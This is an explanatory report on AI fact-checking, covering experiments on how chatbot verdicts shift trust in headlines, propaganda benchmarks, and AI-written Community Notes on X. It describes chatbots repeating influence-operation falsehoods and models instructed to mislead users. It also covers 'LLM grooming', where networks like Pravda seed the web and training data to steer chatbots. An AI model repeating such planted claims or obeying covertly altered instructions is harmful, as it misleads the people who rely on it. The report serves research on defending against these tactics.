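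ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses these data, puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

ChatGPT's errors lowered belief in the true headlines it labeled false by 12.8 percentage points and raised belief in the two false headlines it gave an uncertain verdict on by 9.1. Overall, its fact-checks did not improve discernment. Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18.1 points, mainly because more people believed the true headlines, and confirming true headlines was what ChatGPT did worst.

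ChatGPT 3.5 could not look up recent news, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. People's responses to a wrong verdict may have changed much less. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked the chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again.

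The chatbot judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and whether the headline was true. The table shows how much trust changed after each kind of verdict.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | -0.96 | -1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | -0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | -0.78 | -0.85 |
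| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | -0.49 | -0.66 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, it lowered trust in that headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A chatbot therefore raises average trust in true headlines only if it judges them correctly more often than it calls them false. This one easily did, but it still lowered trust in the true stories it got wrong. If one of those had been a report of real election fraud, the chatbot's correct answers about other stories would not have undone the harm.

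People were less easily persuaded to trust false headlines than to distrust true ones. Even so, the effect of an AI wrongly calling a false headline true is worrying because it would directly help an influence operation. The chatbots that repeated the false accusation against James Talarico made this kind of mistake.

The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain than those for right ones because the chatbot made few mistakes. The researchers also could not choose which headlines it got wrong, and those may have been unusually confusing. The study had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot in between, so some of the change could come from thinking about the story again. DeVerna's experiment had such a group and also found that wrong verdicts reduced belief in true news.

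Answering "unverifiable" can also do harm. It generally lowered trust, including trust in true headlines in the first experiment, although the effects were not always significant. In a data void, an honest system will have to give that answer often, and some readers will probably take it to mean "false".

### Fact-checkers with a political slant

He and his colleagues designed their experiments mainly to find out whether people would listen to a politically slanted fact-checker. One chatbot leaned left and the other right. The researchers instructed each to reflect its side's principles and let it search news outlets only from that side, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the left and Fox News and Breitbart for the right. Both also had to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Participants saw examples of the outlets, and most could tell which way each chatbot leaned.

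In the first experiment, every participant used both chatbots. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it for false ones, even when the chatbot was on the other political side. The political distance between participant and chatbot made no clear difference for false headlines. For true headlines, it mattered mainly when the story also went against the participant's politics. For example, conservatives gained less trust in a true story that was good for Democrats if the chatbot seemed very liberal.

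In the second experiment, participants chose their fact-checker. About 89% of liberals and three quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People will apparently accept verdicts from the other side's chatbot when they have to use it, but most would not choose it.

These results are good news for a developer whose model has a political reputation, but they do not show that slant is harmless, because both chatbots usually gave the right verdict and differed mostly in sources and tone. The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate, and its users had no obvious way to know this.

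A public attack on a chatbot's neutrality can reduce its persuasiveness more than a visible slant does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, used a three-round conversation to try to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

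Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the effect was 28% smaller. Participants wrote more and argued more rather than withdrawing from the conversation. However, this was only one warning before one conversation. A company whose bot corrected politicians every day would probably face many such warnings, and the politicians could issue them without showing that the bot had made a mistake.

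### Whether users would notice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a system that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

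When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and past accuracy made no significant difference. Participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones. All participants in the first experiment were students, and the conversations were about puzzles, not political beliefs they cared about. But people may find it even harder to recognize an unreliable AI when it makes political claims, because feedback on those often comes late or never.

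Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably protect people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people accept more answers, and that when the explanations were one-sided, an especially high share of the answers they accepted were wrong. People did best when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. These results are tentative because each group had only 25 participants, but a developer could easily adopt this format, and it might also make it harder to mislead people with true statements.

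Who writes a deployed system's instructions is therefore unusually important. In the conspiracy experiments, the same model could inform or mislead depending on its instructions, which participants never saw. An employee, a government or an intruder who could edit those instructions could turn a trusted correction service against its users. He et al. point out that only a few companies control such models, and that xAI has already configured Grok to be "not woke". A truth constraint would limit the damage only if the person changing the instructions could not also remove it. A developer would therefore have to build the constraint into the model's training or give outsiders a way to check the instructions. The developer would also have to test accuracy separately, since a model told to be truthful can still make mistakes.

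## Tests of how accurately AI models judge claims

Published scores for AI fact-checking range from close to chance to nearly perfect. Much of this spread comes from the tests, which use different claims and count different things as mistakes. The main chatbots of 2026 are right most of the time about false stories that journalists have already refuted. They are much less reliable in the first hours of a story, when an automated reply would be most useful.

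### What counts as a mistake

In some tests, researchers compare a model's ratings of claims with those published by professional fact-checkers and count any difference as an error. In others, they ask questions based on known propaganda, and the model fails if it repeats the false story or accepts it as a premise. Researchers also audit what chatbots told people about news events that were still unfolding.

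A model's failure rate can depend a lot on what counts as a failure. In May 2026, Forum AI published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

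Failure rates can also be confusing when they combine refusals with false answers, because in counterspeech, declining to respond is a much smaller mistake than posting something false. NewsGuard (2025) collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots in June 2025. About 28% repeated a false claim and 12% gave no real answer, which NewsGuard added together as a 40% failure rate. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), also from NewsGuard, reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond.

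NewsGuard also includes requests to write propaganda and questions that assume the false claim is true. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends this on the grounds that some users have an agenda. That is reasonable for a safety test, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often models answer neutral questions falsely.

Tests built on propaganda have a more basic problem. They contain only false stories, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. ChatGPT 3.5 would have scored very well on such a test, although it failed to confirm most of the true headlines in the 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

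### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

DeVerna later led a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". An answer of "False" counted as wrong if PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire", even though both labels reject the claim.

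The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is how often the model was right when it used that label, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that label that the model identified. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average F1 across the six labels. A perfect score is 1, and picking labels at random would score about 0.17 at best.

Models that relied only on what they had learned in training scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Letting them reason at length before answering added just 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, but Google's models rarely found useful pages. Giving the models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90.

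The low scores probably understate how well the models would do at counterspeech, since a reply to a false post doesn't need to distinguish "False" from "Pants on Fire". The high score overstates the model's ability, because PolitiFact's journalists had already investigated the claims and the model mostly had to apply their findings. Applying existing fact-checks is still useful, because false claims often come back. But people have to keep writing new ones, and Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking partnership leaves less money for that work.

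The models that searched the web almost always chose sources that NewsGuard rated as credible. However, those sources leaned left overall, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. A developer's system could therefore be accurate and still cite sources that give conservatives a reason to distrust it.

### Questions built on propaganda

In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six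 chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

An answer passed only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots passed about three quarters of the time. Some failing answers were still partly helpful. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

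The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories it was asked about, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also compared how often chatbots, AI summaries and the first page of ordinary search links offered nothing relevant that challenged the falsehood. This happened less often with chatbots than with the links, and more often with AI summaries.

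Each chatbot answered only 30 questions, so a single answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. A bigger limitation for counterspeech is that rebuttals were probably already online, because NewsGuard had investigated every story before the test and some were months old. NPR also judged only the gist of each answer. A separate study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, which NPR cites, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited.

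The Institute of the Estonian Language's leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, includes a 2026 benchmark of how well models resist Russian propaganda without web search. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute put 75 questions to 60 models in three languages, covering 14 Russian narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each answer from 1 (repeats the Russian line) to 5.

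Claude Fable 5 came first with an overall score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did well. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that all four Mistral models scored below 40%. An Anthropic model graded the answers, including those from the Claude models, and it may have favoured answers written in a style like its own. Disinformation experts validated the grading, which makes a large bias less likely.

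These scores are for models without the tools that a finished product adds. Mistral told Euronews (2026), when discussing another study, that its Vibe Work product has safeguards that the raw models lack. But a developer that built a counterspeech system from a raw model would have to add such safeguards itself.

BNN's *Pētījums* (2026) reports that loaded questions in some cases nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer. ISD, a think tank that tested four chatbots in five languages, similarly found that questions biased in Russia's favour drew more citations of Russian state sources. A model replying automatically to posts would often face loaded wording, because misleading posts usually present their claims as established fact.

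### Subjects and languages

Models judge claims most accurately on subjects that many reliable people have written about. That helps explain why GPT-4 Turbo made so few factual errors in the original conspiracy experiments, even without web search. For the same reason, models should do well on settled scientific questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, though the audits described here focus on politics and don't measure accuracy on science separately.

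Local stories are harder for AI models to judge. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, on ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers about Taiwan and 20% about the West. A likely reason is that few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news, while Chinese state media cover it heavily. But each group had only five stories, so one unusually convincing story could account for part of the gap.

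The chatbots also repeated falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33%) than in English (24%), although ChatGPT and Gemini did slightly better in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

Chatbots can cite hostile-state sources more often in widely spoken languages than in small ones, although people often assume that they are least reliable in small languages. In a larger study, researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence asked Claude, Gemini and search tools from OpenAI and Google 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises the 18,263 answers. Of the Russian answers, 34.6% cited at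 least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4% of the Latvian ones. In a similar study of Sweden's election, the rate was below 1% in Somali.

The chatbots answered most checkable questions accurately, and citing these sources does not in itself make an answer wrong. The researchers were concerned that the chatbots rarely told readers who controlled the source. Still, the comparison suggests that a language is risky when one state dominates what people publish in it. Small languages also have too little training material. The Estonian institute found that the quality of answers in Estonian was uneven and that some newer models did worse than their predecessors.

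### The first hours of a story

After Iran retaliated against Israel in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv got more than 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes replies that contradicted each other within the same minute. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and others cited text that was not in the video.

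Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Afterward, Grok cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, but still sometimes said the footage looked real. Much of the improvement came from people's work. If models also drafted the notes, Grok might rely on another model's mistake.

Accurate news did not always help Grok judge images. When users asked about another fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok sometimes cited real reports of Iranian strikes as evidence that the video was genuine. The reports showed that such an attack was plausible, but not that the footage was real. Even the 2025 system could withhold judgement, however. Grok was more careful with a text rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and in more than 170 replies it consistently said it could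 not verify the claim.

The false video about James Talarico exposed the same weakness 16 months later, in October 2026. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections. Yet almost 24 hours after the video appeared, their tools repeated its claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the pages cited by Google's AI Overview didn't mention the matter.

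A chatbot with web access turns a question into a search, retrieves the closest matches and writes an answer from them. For an old rumour, the matches include news reports and fact-checks. In a data void, the only pages that mention both the person and the accusation may come from the operation itself and from people who repeated its claim. Copies on several websites can then look like independent confirmation.

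The wording of the question made things worse, because somebody had accused Talarico, so a bare "yes" was literally true but badly misleading. A good answer would have included a warning that the accusation came from an unverified video and that no independent source supported it. Brandt wants AI companies to give this sort of warning whenever sources are thin, as many search engines already do. An automated replier could go further and not reply until several independent sources had reported on a claim, but it would lose much of its speed advantage.

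Fact-checkers could also compare the new story with a similar false accusation that Storm-1516 had spread against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the previous election campaign. A model with a record of the group's methods could have mentioned the resemblance, which would have been a reason for suspicion but not proof that the new story was false.

### Seeding the web for chatbots

Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. Other operations seem to target them deliberately, a tactic researchers call LLM (large language model) grooming. The best-known example is the Pravda network, whose websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024, and by March 2025 it had about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard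 counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread just 207 false claims. Hardly anyone visits the sites, so Riddle, a publication about Russian affairs, and others conclude that the content is meant for machines.

Seeding could work through search, when a chatbot retrieves one of the pages, or through training, when a developer collects the pages as text for its next model. The evidence on search is mixed. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test a month later in which ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 were asked 13 questions, with repeats from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it.

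The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, all 34 answers that cited Pravda came from very specific questions, either NewsGuard's or ones they had written to match Pravda stories. They conclude that the network gets into answers mostly when no reliable source has covered the subject. Their thirteen questions are too few to settle how common the problem is, but the much larger Latvian study had similar results. In that study, the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the references to hostile sources, far fewer than openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik.

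Chatbots will therefore seldom repeat Pravda's claims to ordinary users. A counterspeech system is at greater risk of repeating them, because it would deal mainly with the obscure, specific stories for which seeding works.

Less is known about training. Lin and Blachez cite a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which examined text about China's political leaders and institutions in a widely used open training dataset. Almost a quarter of that text overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media. The finding shows that text published in large volumes gets into training data. It doesn't show that deliberate seeding works, because state media produce this text for many reasons. Publishing can also help those countering influence operations. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that models may answer much better once fact-checks enter their training data.

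Russia is not the only country to try this. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created it, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. It is unknown whether the site changed any chatbot's answers.

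### Why most of an accurate checker's flags can be wrong

Test sets contain many false claims, whereas most posts on a social platform are true or make no factual claim. A checker's accuracy score on a test set can therefore overstate how often its flags would be right on a platform. Suppose 2% of a platform's 1,000,000 posts are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false posts but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18,000 of the 20,000 false posts and 49,000 of the other 980,000, so only about 27% of its 67,000 flags would be right.

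If each flag led to a public reply, the system would wrongly correct nearly three people for each one it rightly corrected. An error rate of 5% may also be optimistic, since the GPT-5.1 chatbot tested by He and colleagues was wrong more often. However, some of its errors were "unverifiable" verdicts, which the system would not have to post.

The share of a checker's flags that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of posts that are false, s is the share of false posts the checker catches, and f is the share of other posts it wrongly flags. The table keeps s at 90% and f at 5% and varies only p.

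| Share of posts that are false | False posts flagged, per 1,000 checked | Other posts flagged, per 1,000 checked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The same checker's flags go from mostly wrong to mostly right because someone has selected the posts first. Users do some of this selection when they tag a chatbot or request a note, but a bot that scans everything and replies unasked has to work with unselected posts. For 90% of its flags on those posts to be correct while it still catches 90% of the false ones, it would have to cut the share of accurate posts it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.2%.

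The table makes selection look better than it is, because it assumes that the checker is equally accurate whichever claims are selected. People are more likely to ask about confusing posts, recent events and doubtful videos, which are also the hardest for models to judge. An operation can also manipulate the selection, for example by having its accounts repeatedly ask a bot to check true stories in the hope that it makes a mistake.

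A developer could instead select posts that repeat a claim fact-checkers have already refuted. Most of these posts would be false, and the model would have the kind of evidence that raised scores to 0.90 in the PolitiFact test. It would still need to recognise posts that quote the claim to mock or deny it. This approach would have missed the Talarico video on its first morning, but it could have responded to copies that people shared after the first fact-check appeared.

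## Field trials of AI-written Community Notes on X

A model that replies to posts makes fewer public mistakes if people choose the posts and others check its drafts. Community Notes works roughly this way. Users request notes on posts they doubt, AI note writers and volunteers propose notes, and volunteers' ratings determine which ones everyone sees. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outside researchers can study AI-written corrections under real conditions. Raters seem to like AI-written notes at least as much as human-written ones. But their approval is indirect evidence of accuracy, and little of this work targets influence operations.

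### How the bridging algorithm decides

X began testing Community Notes in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, and started showing notes beneath posts in November 2022. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, and other volunteers rate each one helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A bridging algorithm favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Under a majority vote, the political camp with more raters could push its own notes through and block the other side's.

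The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. As Laprevotte explains in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), it predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall mean, i(u) is how generous the rater tends to be, and i(n) is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint. The algorithm infers these viewpoints by looking for the values that best fit all the ratings on the site. In practice, negative rater viewpoints correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. To appear in public, a note generally needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between -0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several further checks.

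The table shows two invented notes that each got 100 ratings, 75 "helpful" and 25 "not helpful". In this example, μ + i(u) is 0.2 for every rater, and viewpoint is -1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| Note | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Note term | Note viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 0.30 | -0.5 | Stays hidden |
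| B | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 0.55 | 0 | Can appear |

Both notes would get the same majority, but the algorithm attributes much of note A's support to politics, which leaves too little for the note term.

The algorithm also pulls the note term toward zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. If the ratings exceed what the other terms predict by an average of R, a note with k ratings gets a note term of R × k/(k + 9). A note with 10 ratings needs an R of about 0.76 to reach the threshold, while one with 100 needs only 0.44. This makes it harder for a few coordinated accounts to get a note over the threshold, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Of 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every other test in the core algorithm, Laprevotte found that about a third would also reach the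 threshold if they got more ratings like the ones they already had.

### What notes do to a post, and how late they arrive

Once a note appears on a post, it can greatly reduce the post's spread. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimate that displaying a note cut reposts by an average of 62%. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, put the reduction at 45.7%. Neither team could assign notes at random, so both estimated how the same posts would have spread without notes. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are large.

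Over a post's whole life, however, Slaughter and colleagues found only 11.4% fewer reposts. The two figures together imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues similarly found that half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within 5.75 hours, by which time only 13.5% of helpful notes were visible.

AI can shorten only part of this delay. Somebody must first doubt a post enough to request or write a note, and the finished note must then wait for ratings. Among notes that got a verdict in seven months of data, the median wait for it was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. Even if a model wrote a note as soon as a post went up, the note would often appear after most of the early audience had seen the post.

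### AI and human notes on the same posts

X opened Community Notes to AI note writers in 2025, and the first one started that September. Anyone who is not already a contributor can connect a program to the system, and X marks the program's notes as AI-generated on the rating form. Nathan Young, an independent developer, describes an early success in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025). His team's notes got more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

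*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most careful comparison of AI and human note writers. The researchers ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes for 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because there was too little evidence.

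The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, but only 814 posts had both kinds of notes. These notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed to the public | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average note term | 0.25 | 0.24 |
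| Average note term, using only raters who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Human-written notes were displayed at a higher rate than AI-written ones. But people could write notes at any time, while X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the algorithm doesn't display notes with few ratings.

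Li and Bakker therefore made two further comparisons. In the first, they modelled each rating separately, allowing for the rater's viewpoint and for differences between raters and between notes. Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. In the second, they kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post and ran the scoring algorithm again. AI notes again did slightly better. The algorithm would have shown 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

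The advantage depended on raters' political leanings. It was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones, and the researchers' fitted curve implies that raters furthest to the right preferred human notes. Since a note needs support from both sides to be displayed, approval from the centre and left may not be enough.

AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, probably because the program had no specialised tools for detecting fake images. This gap is important because influence operations use a lot of such content.

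Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and criticised them less often as biased or argumentative. The main complaint was that the note wasn't needed, which raters said in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes and 26% of critical ratings of human notes. The program sometimes took jokes, satire and personal opinions for factual claims. Raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often.

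When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. This is good evidence that a competent AI writer can satisfy Community Notes raters about as well as volunteers do. But the evidence concerns one program, and the AI writer chose which posts to include in the analysis of individual ratings.

### Seven months of public data

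*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, covers all the AI accounts that X had approved. It also argues against European-style regulation of platforms. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

This seems to contradict the field study, in which the raw display rate favoured people. The difference probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned, which tend to be widely seen, while people can write about any post. Many human notes warn of cryptocurrency scams that few raters look at. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same widely seen posts and found a human display rate twice R Street's figure. Much of the AI accounts' apparent advantage therefore comes from working on posts that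 more raters see.

R Street tried to correct for scarce ratings by counting only notes that had received a final verdict. Of these, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful. But the notes that get a verdict are not a random sample, and a writer can raise this percentage by withdrawing weak notes before raters reject them, as X's own AI writer now does.

The human baseline probably includes some automated notes too. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers*, a November 2025 analysis in *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes an account outside the official AI programme that had produced more than 50,000 notes in a year, all warning about deceptive websites. R Street identified AI writers by their official status, so it probably counted this account as a person.

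R Street also found that AI writers labelled 39% of the posts they wrote about as manipulated media, compared with 13% for human writers. R Street suggests that AI has a natural advantage in detecting altered images. But the labels show only what the writers alleged, and Li and Bakker found that AI's advantage nearly disappeared for manipulated media.

Half of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes included the complaint that the note was unnecessary. One bot correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary. A fact-checking benchmark would not detect this fault, because the statements in the notes were often true.

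### Who wrote half of the notes

The first successful AI writers seemed to be a few hobby projects. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reported that an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes since September, of which 174 were rated helpful. The most successful human writer had 105 helpful notes out of 443. Around then, eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes displayed each day.

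Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing* that the AI share was about 23% by February 2026, and Mantzarlis expected it to reach 50% by December. It reached that level in May, when eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes in the first three weeks, according to Indicator, the publication the two write for. R Street's average of 13.9% is much lower because its data start when AI writers had barely begun and stop in March.

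Indicator described the people behind these accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and R Street could not identify most of them. The answer came in September 2026 from Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs X and develops Grok. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that the company's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed between 2 and 29 June and 52% of those displayed.

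The Community Writer uses several accounts, which the company lists in the program's published code. It submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, or roughly 1,430 a day, and X allows each AI account at most 500 notes a day, so it must have used at least three accounts. The program wrote 52% of displayed notes in June, so the company probably ran most of the eight accounts that had written 50.3% in May. Independent writers exist but are a small part of the system. Of 65 accounts that had started the admission process, 19 were still publishing.

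### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer receives posts through the same interface as any other AI note writer. X sorts candidate posts into four feeds by how many users have questioned them. In June, the smallest feed had about 430 posts a day, each with several explicit requests for a note. The largest had about 24,400, and a post could enter it after a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether it was true. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten for the smallest.

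The program first uses a model to predict whether a post is likely to end up with a displayed note, based on the post's text, how fast it is spreading, and its author's followers and history with Community Notes. It drops posts that too few people will see, because their notes would never collect enough ratings.

Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts. One is a general model, Grok 4.20, with detailed instructions. The other was trained further on Community Notes data to write the kind of notes raters have found helpful. Both can search the web and X, and either can decline to write a note. The program takes up to three drafts from each version and keeps the best one, using a model that predicts whether raters will think the note answers the claim without adding opinion.

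Three further checks decide whether to submit the draft:

- A specially trained Grok model predicts whether raters will find the note helpful.
- Another check compares the draft with the program's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a recognisable mistake.
- If the post contains pictures or video, a third check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. A note claiming that a video is old must cite a source with the same video.

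After submitting a note, the program checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if they suggest it will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It can also try again on posts it first saw very early, or propose a revised note after one hour and again after three hours.

The table follows the posts in the largest feed over the 28 days.

| Stage | Posts | Share of the previous stage |
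|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed on by the first prediction | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Grok drafted a note | 76,787 | 65.8% |
| The program submitted a note | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| X displayed the note | 946 | 10.5% |

The program drafted a note for 11% of the posts in the feed but submitted one for only 1.3%, and raters kept nine out of ten of those from being displayed. About one post in 720 ended up with a displayed note. Such heavy filtering makes sense because, when false posts are rare, most of the posts that an accurate checker flags can be true.

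The first filter also removed almost a quarter of the posts in the feed that volunteers went on to correct successfully. It reduced the feed's coverage of posts on which people had written a helpful note from 73% to 56%.

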